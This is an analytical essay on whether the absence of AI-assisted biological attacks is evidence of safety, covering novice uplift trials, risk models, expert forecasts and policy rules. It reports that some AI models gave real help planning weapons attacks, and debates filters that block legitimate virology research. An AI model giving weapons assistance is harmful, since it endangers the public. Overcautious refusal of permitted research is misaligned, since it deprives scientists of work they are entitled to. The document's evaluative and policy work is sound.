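In a randomised trial, the researchers know how many people tried, because they recruited them. Nobody knows how many people have tried to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so the absence of known successes could mean none out of two or none out of 500. A trial also has a comparison group that does the same tasks without the chatbot. The researchers assign people to the groups at random, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. They also record the results of everyone who fails, whereas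 a plotter who fails usually tells nobody.

But a trial can't show how many people want to attack anyone, or whether they would get past suppliers and the police.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind a chatbot.) In summer 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

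Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received training in the tasks, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because only nine people completed the tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

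The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results favored the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Its biggest lead was in growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, although one significant result among several comparisons is not very surprising.

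After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that combined the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect and a doubling, but an effect larger than about 2.6 times is unlikely. The trial is therefore good evidence against the claim that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists in a summer, but weak evidence against a more moderate uplift, which a government would still want to know about.

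Participants had some advantages over a real plotter. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But a plotter could take longer than eight weeks and would have more time to learn how to use the models. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a chatbot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

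### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the weak result is that lab work requires tacit knowledge, and a chatbot can't do the physical work for the user. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

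Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two explanations by reading the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one of the core tasks, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent (12 of 56) that had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

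The 41 percent may be too favorable, because people who chose correctly were probably better at the rest of the work too. SecureBio, which published the analysis with RAND, also has a position in this debate. Nine days earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued on its site, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Still, the notebooks are better evidence than the order forms, and they show that some of the failures began with the advice.

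Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. In the next trial, these models should help more if poor advice held people back in 2025, but they may not if the main problem was poor manual skill.

### Trials before and since

The earlier trials mostly tested planning. Among these, RAND's 2023 experiment found no significant benefit, while Anthropic's trials of Claude 4 found a large one. Anthropic ran two more uplift trials in 2026, both for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario.

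No one has published a large laboratory trial with models from 2026. The nearest substitutes use computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). On one test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times reports, novices with AI scored 28 percent and leading experts 22 percent. But the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent without human help, about twice as high as the novices with AI, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models.

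Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports two findings from the UK's AI Security Institute that seem to clash with the Hong trial but may be compatible with it. The first is that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. This fits with Hong's findings, since writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. The second is that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is difficult to interpret without knowing how many similar people would have succeeded without AI. In the Hong trial, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task specialists had expected most beginners to fail.

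The choice of comparison group can change what a trial measures. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices who used the company's Beam model wrote lower-scoring plans than novices who used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. This suggests that Beam adds little to what people can already download, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial does not show that Beam gives little uplift over the internet, because both models could give a lot. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

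### Skilled groups and stale results

A trial of beginners provides little evidence about trained people. Experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which many of Hong's participants could not do. Experts may also need different help, such as advice on designing something new rather than following a known method.

Suppose an attack requires a sound plan and good laboratory work, and AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 30 to 60 percent for everyone. A novice with a 5 percent chance of doing the laboratory work well would go from a 1.5 to a 3 percent chance of success. A specialist with an 80 percent chance would go from 24 to 48 percent. AI doubles both chances of success, but it adds 1.5 percentage points for the novice and 24 for the specialist. The specialist may gain much less if he already knows how to write the plan. Only a trial with specialists could measure their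 gain, and it would be harder to run than a trial with novices. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants, but such evaluations can't easily include the invention of a weapon.

Trial results also go out of date, as does a record of no attacks involving an old model. A researcher on the Hong trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models used in the trial were at least six months old. Benchmarks are quicker to run, but Epoch AI finds that models have gone from below expert level in early 2023 to nearly perfect scores on most public biology tests, so these tests can no longer be used to distinguish strong models from one another.

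Researchers can repeat a trial with the latest model, though, which they can't do with a deployment record. The METR post proposes a large trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but later ones should be faster. The proposal works only where a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so that result would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

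### How GovAI turns skill into risk

Even with a perfect trial, a government would not know how much to worry about an extra 10 percent of successful beginners. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to answer this question for one kind of attack, in which a lone person or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He wrote the paper at GovAI, a research organisation, before he became a senior author on the Hong trial.

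For each group of people, the annual probability of such an epidemic is roughly

number of people × share able to make the virus × share who get past other defences × share who try that year × share of attacks that start an epidemic.

The table gives Righetti's central values without and with advanced AI help. The last row simply multiplies them.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
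|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Get past other defences | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Try in a given year, per million able people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks that start an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

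(Righetti's own table labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but his totals fit better if it is the share who get through.)

The last row adds up to 0.17 percent a year without AI help and 1.4 percent with it. Righetti gets 0.15 and 1.0 percent because he runs simulations over a range of values for each step. His 90 percent ranges are very wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI help and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. His central estimate for an epidemic is about 2.5 million deaths, and he puts the increase from AI help at 12,000 expected deaths a year.

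In this calculation, PhDs account for about 70 percent of the risk without AI, but science graduates account for over 60 percent with it, because there are so many of them. Trials of beginners therefore matter for the model, even though an individual specialist is more dangerous.

The higher estimate assumes that a trial finds AI enabling another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, that an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory, and that nobody adds new safeguards. The Hong trial did not find such a gain. But its confidence interval includes an increase in the success rate from 6.6 to about 17 percent with AI, so it doesn't quite rule out a gain of ten percentage points even on its easier tasks.

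Estimates of how many people would try are much less well supported than estimates of laboratory skill, because no experiment can measure that number. Righetti assumes that AI would double the rate at which people try, except among the PhDs. If the rate stayed the same, the total in the table would be 0.8 percent instead of 1.4. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". That is probably right, but the model depends on how many exceptions there are among hundreds of millions of people.

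Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. The medians were 0.1 percent a year without advanced AI help and 0.6 percent with it. This gives Righetti's figures some support, though the support would be stronger if the reviewers had made their estimates before reading his.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute asked

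In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a wider set of events, human-caused epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that AI had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

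The experts thought safeguards could undo most of that increase. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4 percent with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong protection on AI models. Open-weight models make that protection hard to achieve.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists on this test before 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, before the study came out.

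Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the institute, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3 percent, not 1.5 percent. This may be partly because the panel was different, with a larger share of superforecasters, and because the 1.5 percent estimate had assumed several capabilities rather than one. But people may also overestimate how strongly they will react to a future test result.

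The same panel predicted the outcome of the Hong trial, and overestimated the chatbots.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI passed a written test sooner than experts had expected, but it helped beginners in the laboratory less than they had expected. These errors are in opposite directions, which makes it hard to correct the risk estimates for them.

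After hearing the result, 65 members of the panel answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Someone who based an estimate of 0.3 percent annual risk on one outbreak in 333 years of observation would need another 167 years without an outbreak to lower it to 0.2 percent. One trial with nine successes lowered the panel's median by the same amount, which may be more than such an imprecise result justified.

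The panel also thought that a future trial with success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without it would justify a risk estimate of 0.7 percent. In Righetti's model the effect is larger, with a gain of ten percentage points multiplying the risk by about seven. The comparison is inexact because his threshold involves a harder virus and help with planning, while the panel's estimate includes laboratory accidents, so AI would leave more of that risk unchanged.

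### Can anyone check these forecasts?

The absence of attacks is compatible with all of these experiments and forecasts. A fivefold uplift could go unnoticed if hardly anyone is trying. Suppose one person a year makes a serious attempt, and AI raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The probability of three years without a mass-casualty attack would still be 98.5 percent. With 100 serious attempts a year, it would be only 22 percent, and the absence of attacks would start to count against a fivefold uplift.

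For the same reason, experience can hardly test the final numbers. By the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation, distinguishing an annual risk of 0.15 percent from one of 1.0 percent would take about 350 years without an event. Righetti expects four attacks that fail to start an epidemic for every one that succeeds, so counting the failures as well would cut the wait to about 70 years, if someone recognised them.

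The steps leading to those numbers are easier to test. After seeing the Hong results, the panel predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Five successes among 77 people would be about 9,000 times as probable if the true rate with current models were 7 percent as if it were 25 percent. An eight-week repeat could therefore show whether the panel was badly wrong about laboratory skill, but not how many people with that skill would ever use it to attack anyone.

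## The dispute over how much weight the absence deserves

Neither trials nor forecasts can establish how many people would use AI to carry out an attack, so people who know the same evidence still disagree about what the lack of attacks shows. Some find it reassuring, and a few treat it as weak evidence of safety. Others think it is almost no evidence and that waiting for an attack would be reckless. They disagree partly about how likely an attack is and partly about what companies and governments should do, which is a separate question.

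### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin's summary of the report describes the downside of acting early as lost innovation, and notes that the report does not recommend specific policies.

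The dilemma holds only if waiting eventually brings better evidence. A government that waits three more years for a biological attack will probably see none, so it will have accepted the risks of delay and learned almost nothing. Waiting for the next laboratory trial makes more sense, because a trial can finish within a year or two and its result could be positive or negative.

### The case for being reassured

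Peter Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel describes how people feared more powerful weapons than terrorists could make. After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Osama bin Laden had told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had material for a bomb, a claim Bergen thinks was almost certainly false. Islamic State later had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it produced only fairly crude chemical weapons.

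If groups with money, territory and scientists did so badly, a person with a laptop seems unlikely to do much better. People who want to kill also have easier methods. Bergen points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as were killed by the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a leading weapons researcher.

But Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups, so he does not conclude that this history is reassuring for the AI era. One of his reasons is that the warnings now come from the leaders of AI companies rather than from politicians. That is a weak reason, since a company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it. He also cites better evidence, a test of 27 AI models by Tech Against Terrorism. Fifteen gave information about weapons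 of mass destruction that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack.

In 2024, scientific evidence of the risk was also lacking. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. One early exercise had suggested that chatbots could help students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. Later studies added one. In the largest, OpenAI tested 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and found that GPT-4 did not improve their performance by a statistically significant amount.

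Peppin and colleagues did not rule out danger from later models, and the trials of Claude 4 have since found a large effect on planning. Their advice to study the other steps of an attack as well as access to information has held up better.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on those other steps in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that the risk of bioweapons "is real" and expect bioterrorists to find some use for language models. But they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online. They expect existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, also to work against attackers who use AI.

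This is a reason to expect few attacks, and it would be just as strong on the day a new model came out as after four years without an attack. But even if screening kept stopping nine attempts in ten, successful attacks would rise from one to seven if AI raised the number of competent attempts from ten to seventy. The comparison with the internet also assumes that a chatbot supplies only information. If it can explain why a particular experiment failed, it does something that a web page usually can't, although the Hong trial found no clear benefit from this in 2025.

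### The case against waiting

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) states that "we don't think it's acceptable to wait and see" whether a biological event occurs before deciding how strong safeguards should be. OpenAI published it in June 2025, a month before it first treated a product as "High" in biology. The company admitted that its capability assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" and could not definitively predict misuse, but thought the stakes justified acting anyway. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke saying the safeguards needed "near perfection". He wanted human monitors to catch whatever the automated systems missed, quickly enough to prevent harm.

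The best argument for this policy is that a developer can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can undo an attack. This argument doesn't assume that the absence of attacks is worthless as evidence, and OpenAI did not claim that it was.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating AI leads governments to neglect harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure. One of its examples is a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed a California AI safety bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or harmful weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The paper adds that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used demands for more evidence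 to delay regulation.

The comparison with tobacco is of limited help because by the 1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas there is no evidence that AI has helped anyone carry out a biological attack. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right. In other cases they proved wrong, as with the warnings in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

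Another of their examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke up in 1986. Nine safe flights are compatible with a risk of up to 28 percent per flight, so they should have given little reassurance. But NASA had other evidence. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, and some of them argued against the launch. The accident therefore supports acting on warning signs more than it supports acting without evidence.

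Casper and colleagues' main proposal is modest enough to withstand these objections. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a kind of model is substantive, while a duty to register it or report incidents is procedural. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU had enacted requirements for both incident reports and reports on monitoring after release.

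Casper and Kapoor were among Peppin's co-authors on the 2024 review. A researcher can consistently think that the evidence of danger is thin and that governments should make companies collect more of it.

### Weak evidence of safety

Fewer well-known people hold the position between these two, although it is probably the easiest to defend. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what conditions should be met before governments raise an agreed cap on the computing power used to train AI. One possible condition is that existing AI systems cause no serious incidents. Finke calls the absence of incidents "weak evidence" that relaxing the limits is more appropriate than governments had thought. But he thinks it is far from clear that a safe period under the limits is enough to show that development without them would be safe.

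Finke also worries that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. The opposite problem may be more common. A company that wanted the limits lifted would have a reason to avoid looking very hard for misuse, or to blame an incident on the user.

The condition also needs a threshold. Finke cites a repository that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a rule that required zero incidents would probably never allow governments to raise the cap. A rule that covered only mass-casualty attacks would be met every year until the first such attack occurred. Finke rates the condition "high" for how easily governments could verify it, which seems too generous for biological misuse, since an attack can look like a natural outbreak. He recommends that the limits last five years while a new organisation works out conditions based on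 preparedness.

Kaur draws a similar lesson from medicine. Early drug approvals relied on the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators kept using trials but began to require that they be large enough to support the claims companies based on them. A few years without an attack can likewise support modest claims about the risk but not strong ones.

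### Conservation of expected evidence

If an attack would make someone more worried, its absence has to make that person less worried. This follows from the rules of probability and has the name "conservation of expected evidence". For any hypothesis H,

P(H) = P(attack) × P(H | attack) + P(no attack) × P(H | no attack),

where P(H | attack) means the probability of H after an attack. The current probability is an average of the two possible later ones, so if one of them is higher than it, the other must be lower.

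Suppose an analyst gives even odds to annual risks of 0.15 and 1.0 percent, and H is the higher figure. The chance of an attack in the next year is then about 0.57 percent. An attack would raise the probability of H to 87 percent, and a year without one would lower it to 49.8 percent:

0.0057 × 0.869 + 0.9943 × 0.498 = 0.50.

The analyst should expect a tiny chance of an attack that greatly raises their estimate of the risk, and a large chance of no attack, which lowers it very slightly. So anyone who thinks an attack would be evidence about the risk must accept that the absence of attacks is evidence too, though possibly very weak evidence.

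The same rule limits how reassuring the absence can be. For someone who thought an attack had only a 1 percent chance of happening in the past three years, the absence of one can't lower the probability of any hypothesis by more than about one percentage point. If that person feels very safe, it must be for another reason, such as a belief that the laboratory work is too hard.

### How long the quiet would have lasted anyway

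How reassuring the record is depends on how often a dangerous world would have produced the same one. The table gives the chance that four years pass without an attack. The last column assumes that plots begin at the stated rate once capable chatbots arrive, and that each takes two years to prepare.

| True rate of attacks | Four quiet years, no preparation time | Four quiet years, two-year preparation |
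|---|---|---|
| One a year | 2% | 14% |
| One in 5 years | 45% | 67% |
| One in 10 years | 67% | 82% |
| One in 100 years | 96% | 98% |

If attacks that killed more than a hundred people happened once every ten years on average, they would be a serious problem for any government, but the first four years would usually pass without one. In May 1994, for example, a month before Aum Shinrikyo's Matsumoto attack, an official who reviewed the public record would have found about four quiet years since the group's first attempts. Roughly the same amount of time has passed since the first capable chatbots appeared.

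Someone who finds the record reassuring could reply that Aum killed only 13 people in its subway attack, despite having far more money than most plotters. This is a fair reply, but it relies on one well-funded group's poor performance rather than on the number of years without an attack.

### What should change a worried person's mind?

It is harder to say what would count against the view that companies must not wait. Its supporters cannot consistently treat an attack as confirming the danger while treating the absence of attacks as showing only that nobody has attacked yet. By conservation of expected evidence, if an attack would make the danger more probable, the absence of one must make it less probable, even if only slightly.

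OpenAI's policy partly avoids the problem because it depends on capability tests. At the time of its June 2025 post, OpenAI judged o3 to be below "High", so its tests could produce a reassuring result. But developers have tended to strengthen safeguards when they can no longer rule out a danger. It is unclear what result would let them rule it out again for a stronger model.

Some results should reduce the worry considerably, such as a large laboratory trial in which current models gave novices no benefit, or logs showing no attempted misuse at a provider that had already detected planted users in a test. People who oppose waiting could state in advance how far each result would lower their estimate of the risk. The forecasters who lowered theirs after the Hong trial have at least shown that they will revise their estimates when AI gives disappointing results.

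Process regulation raises a similar difficulty. Casper and colleagues treat missing evidence as a reason to start looking, which is sensible at first. But if companies had filed honest, detailed reports for ten years and outside auditors had found very little in them, the lack of evidence would no longer be a reason to look further.

### Acting on a small probability

A person can believe that an attack is unlikely and still support strong safeguards. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a safeguard would halve its annual probability. At an annual risk of 1.0 percent, the safeguard would save an average of 500 lives a year, and at 0.15 percent it would save 75. If the safeguard also caused 200 deaths a year by slowing medical research, it would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the annual risk were above 0.4 percent.

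An analyst who gives even odds to the two rates has an average estimate of 0.575 percent, so the safeguard passes. After three years without an attack, the estimate falls to 0.570 percent and the safeguard still passes. It would take about a century without an attack to bring the estimate below the 0.4 percent threshold. But if the safeguard turned out to lead to 300 deaths a year instead of 200, the threshold would rise to 0.6 percent and the safeguard would fail. With numbers like these, a government would learn more from studying how much research the filters block than from watching for attacks for decades.

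### The costs of caution

Some of the burden of restricting AI models falls on scientists. OpenAI chose to give the general public high-level explanations in areas such as virology and immunology but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. It planned fuller access for vetted institutions. This may work well for a large university, but a small laboratory in a poor country or a researcher without an institution could find it harder to qualify. According to a Belfer Center analysis, rules that go too far could slow biomedical research, while weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

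Caution can also concentrate control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that these policies reduce competition, leave many products dependent on the same few models and their flaws, and give only a few companies' researchers the deep access that safety work requires. They also object in principle to a state restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under such policies, the companies that warn most about biological risk would be among the few still allowed to build the strongest models. That is a reason to want outside evidence for their warnings, though it doesn't make the warnings false.

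AI companies also have limited attention. Ryan Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that they should consider how probable a threat is as well as how large. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and he thinks the companies have done relatively little to stop AI from helping with such attacks. To support his case, he would need to compare how many deaths extra work on each threat would prevent, which nobody has measured. Still, he is right that a company can't justify its priorities by the size of the worst case alone.

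### Would the same reasoning justify anything?

If a small chance of a huge loss justifies restrictions, it might seem to justify almost any restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who favour strong intervention what limits they would set on it, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or restrict researchers' travel. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that if nobody names a limit, demands for government power will keep growing as AI improves. They point out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations reversed most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

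One reply is that a calculation of expected loss also counts the harm done by the restriction. In the earlier example, a safeguard that caused 600 deaths a year would do more harm than good even at the higher risk, because it would prevent only 500. Unlimited demands arise mainly when someone treats the loss as infinite, as some people do with human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that infinities lead to absurd conclusions. The biological attacks in most forecasts would cause terrible but finite losses.

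Their stronger objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities properly, because AI risk has no set of similar past events and no precise model, and forecasters' personal judgements often differ by orders of magnitude. Biological attacks have at least some precedents, but Righetti's estimate for attacks with AI help still runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year. Across that range, the safeguard in the example could be anything from clearly wasteful to obviously necessary.

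But a government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to adopt the safeguard in the example. If it rejects the safeguard, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.4 percent, or as if preserving freedom justified accepting a higher risk. If past events can't support a high estimate of AI risk, they can't support a confidently low one either, so this objection also weakens the argument that the absence of attacks is reassuring.

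Casper and colleagues answer the slippery-slope worry only for process rules. If reporting requirements later lead to tougher regulation, they argue, it will be because officials have seen the information and found it persuasive, and a democratic society should not need protection from information. This argument is convincing for incident reports, but it doesn't help much with a ban on publishing model weights, which removes an option before anyone has seen the evidence.

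Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For biology, they suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so governments can adopt them without first settling how much the absence of AI-enabled attacks shows. OpenAI supports several similar measures and has published a plan for biological resilience, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and that the US government has a poor record of doing so. They also estimate that limits on access can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months. If they are right, the delay is useful only if someone spends it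 preparing.

### Comparing rules for action

The same beliefs can lead to different decisions under different rules.

| Rule | When to restrict a model | What it requires | Effect of another quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | When the harm avoided outweighs the cost | Estimates of probability, harm and cost | A very small reduction in estimated risk |
| Precaution | When a catastrophe is plausible | A definition of "plausible" | Usually none |
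| Capability trigger | When a model passes a dangerous threshold | Good tests and a fixed threshold | None, unless someone revises the threshold |
| Incident trigger | After a serious attack | Detection, and proof that AI contributed | The government keeps waiting |

If the government waits for an incident before acting on mass-casualty attacks, it will act only after at least one attack, and perhaps after several if investigators are slow to identify AI's role.

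Precaution avoids this and does not need precise probabilities. But it gives poor guidance when both choices could end in disaster. A filter that blocks virology questions might prevent an attack, or it might delay a vaccine in the next natural pandemic, so someone who looks only at the worst case can argue for either choice. Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject precaution entirely, but they want stronger justification for it when there is no clear evidence of harm, and stronger still when a less restrictive measure would deal with the risk.

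Calculating expected loss requires people to state their assumptions, so others can see whether they disagree about the danger or the cost. It can also support moderate measures that would be hard to justify under a strict precautionary rule or an incident trigger. The results depend on the quality of the estimates, and a company or agency that wants a particular answer can usually find numbers to produce it.

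A capability trigger replaces the probability of an attack, the hardest number to estimate, with something people can test before release. Under its framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The trigger also partly settles which models to restrict, because a model below the threshold faces no extra restriction. Setting the threshold still requires a judgement about expected loss, since the company has to decide how much help to a novice is too much.

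The rule can fail in several ways. Peppin and colleagues warned against judging the risk from a model's biological abilities alone, which are weak evidence of whether someone can get materials or a laboratory. Finke notes that nobody has a way to specify capability levels that withstands attempts to get around it. If the rule is a company's own policy, the company can change it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons a month before releasing Mythos 5. An outside body could set the threshold in advance and require a public explanation for any change. It could also name the trial results or incident findings that would move the threshold, so that safeguards could be loosened if the evidence is reassuring and tightened if it is alarming.
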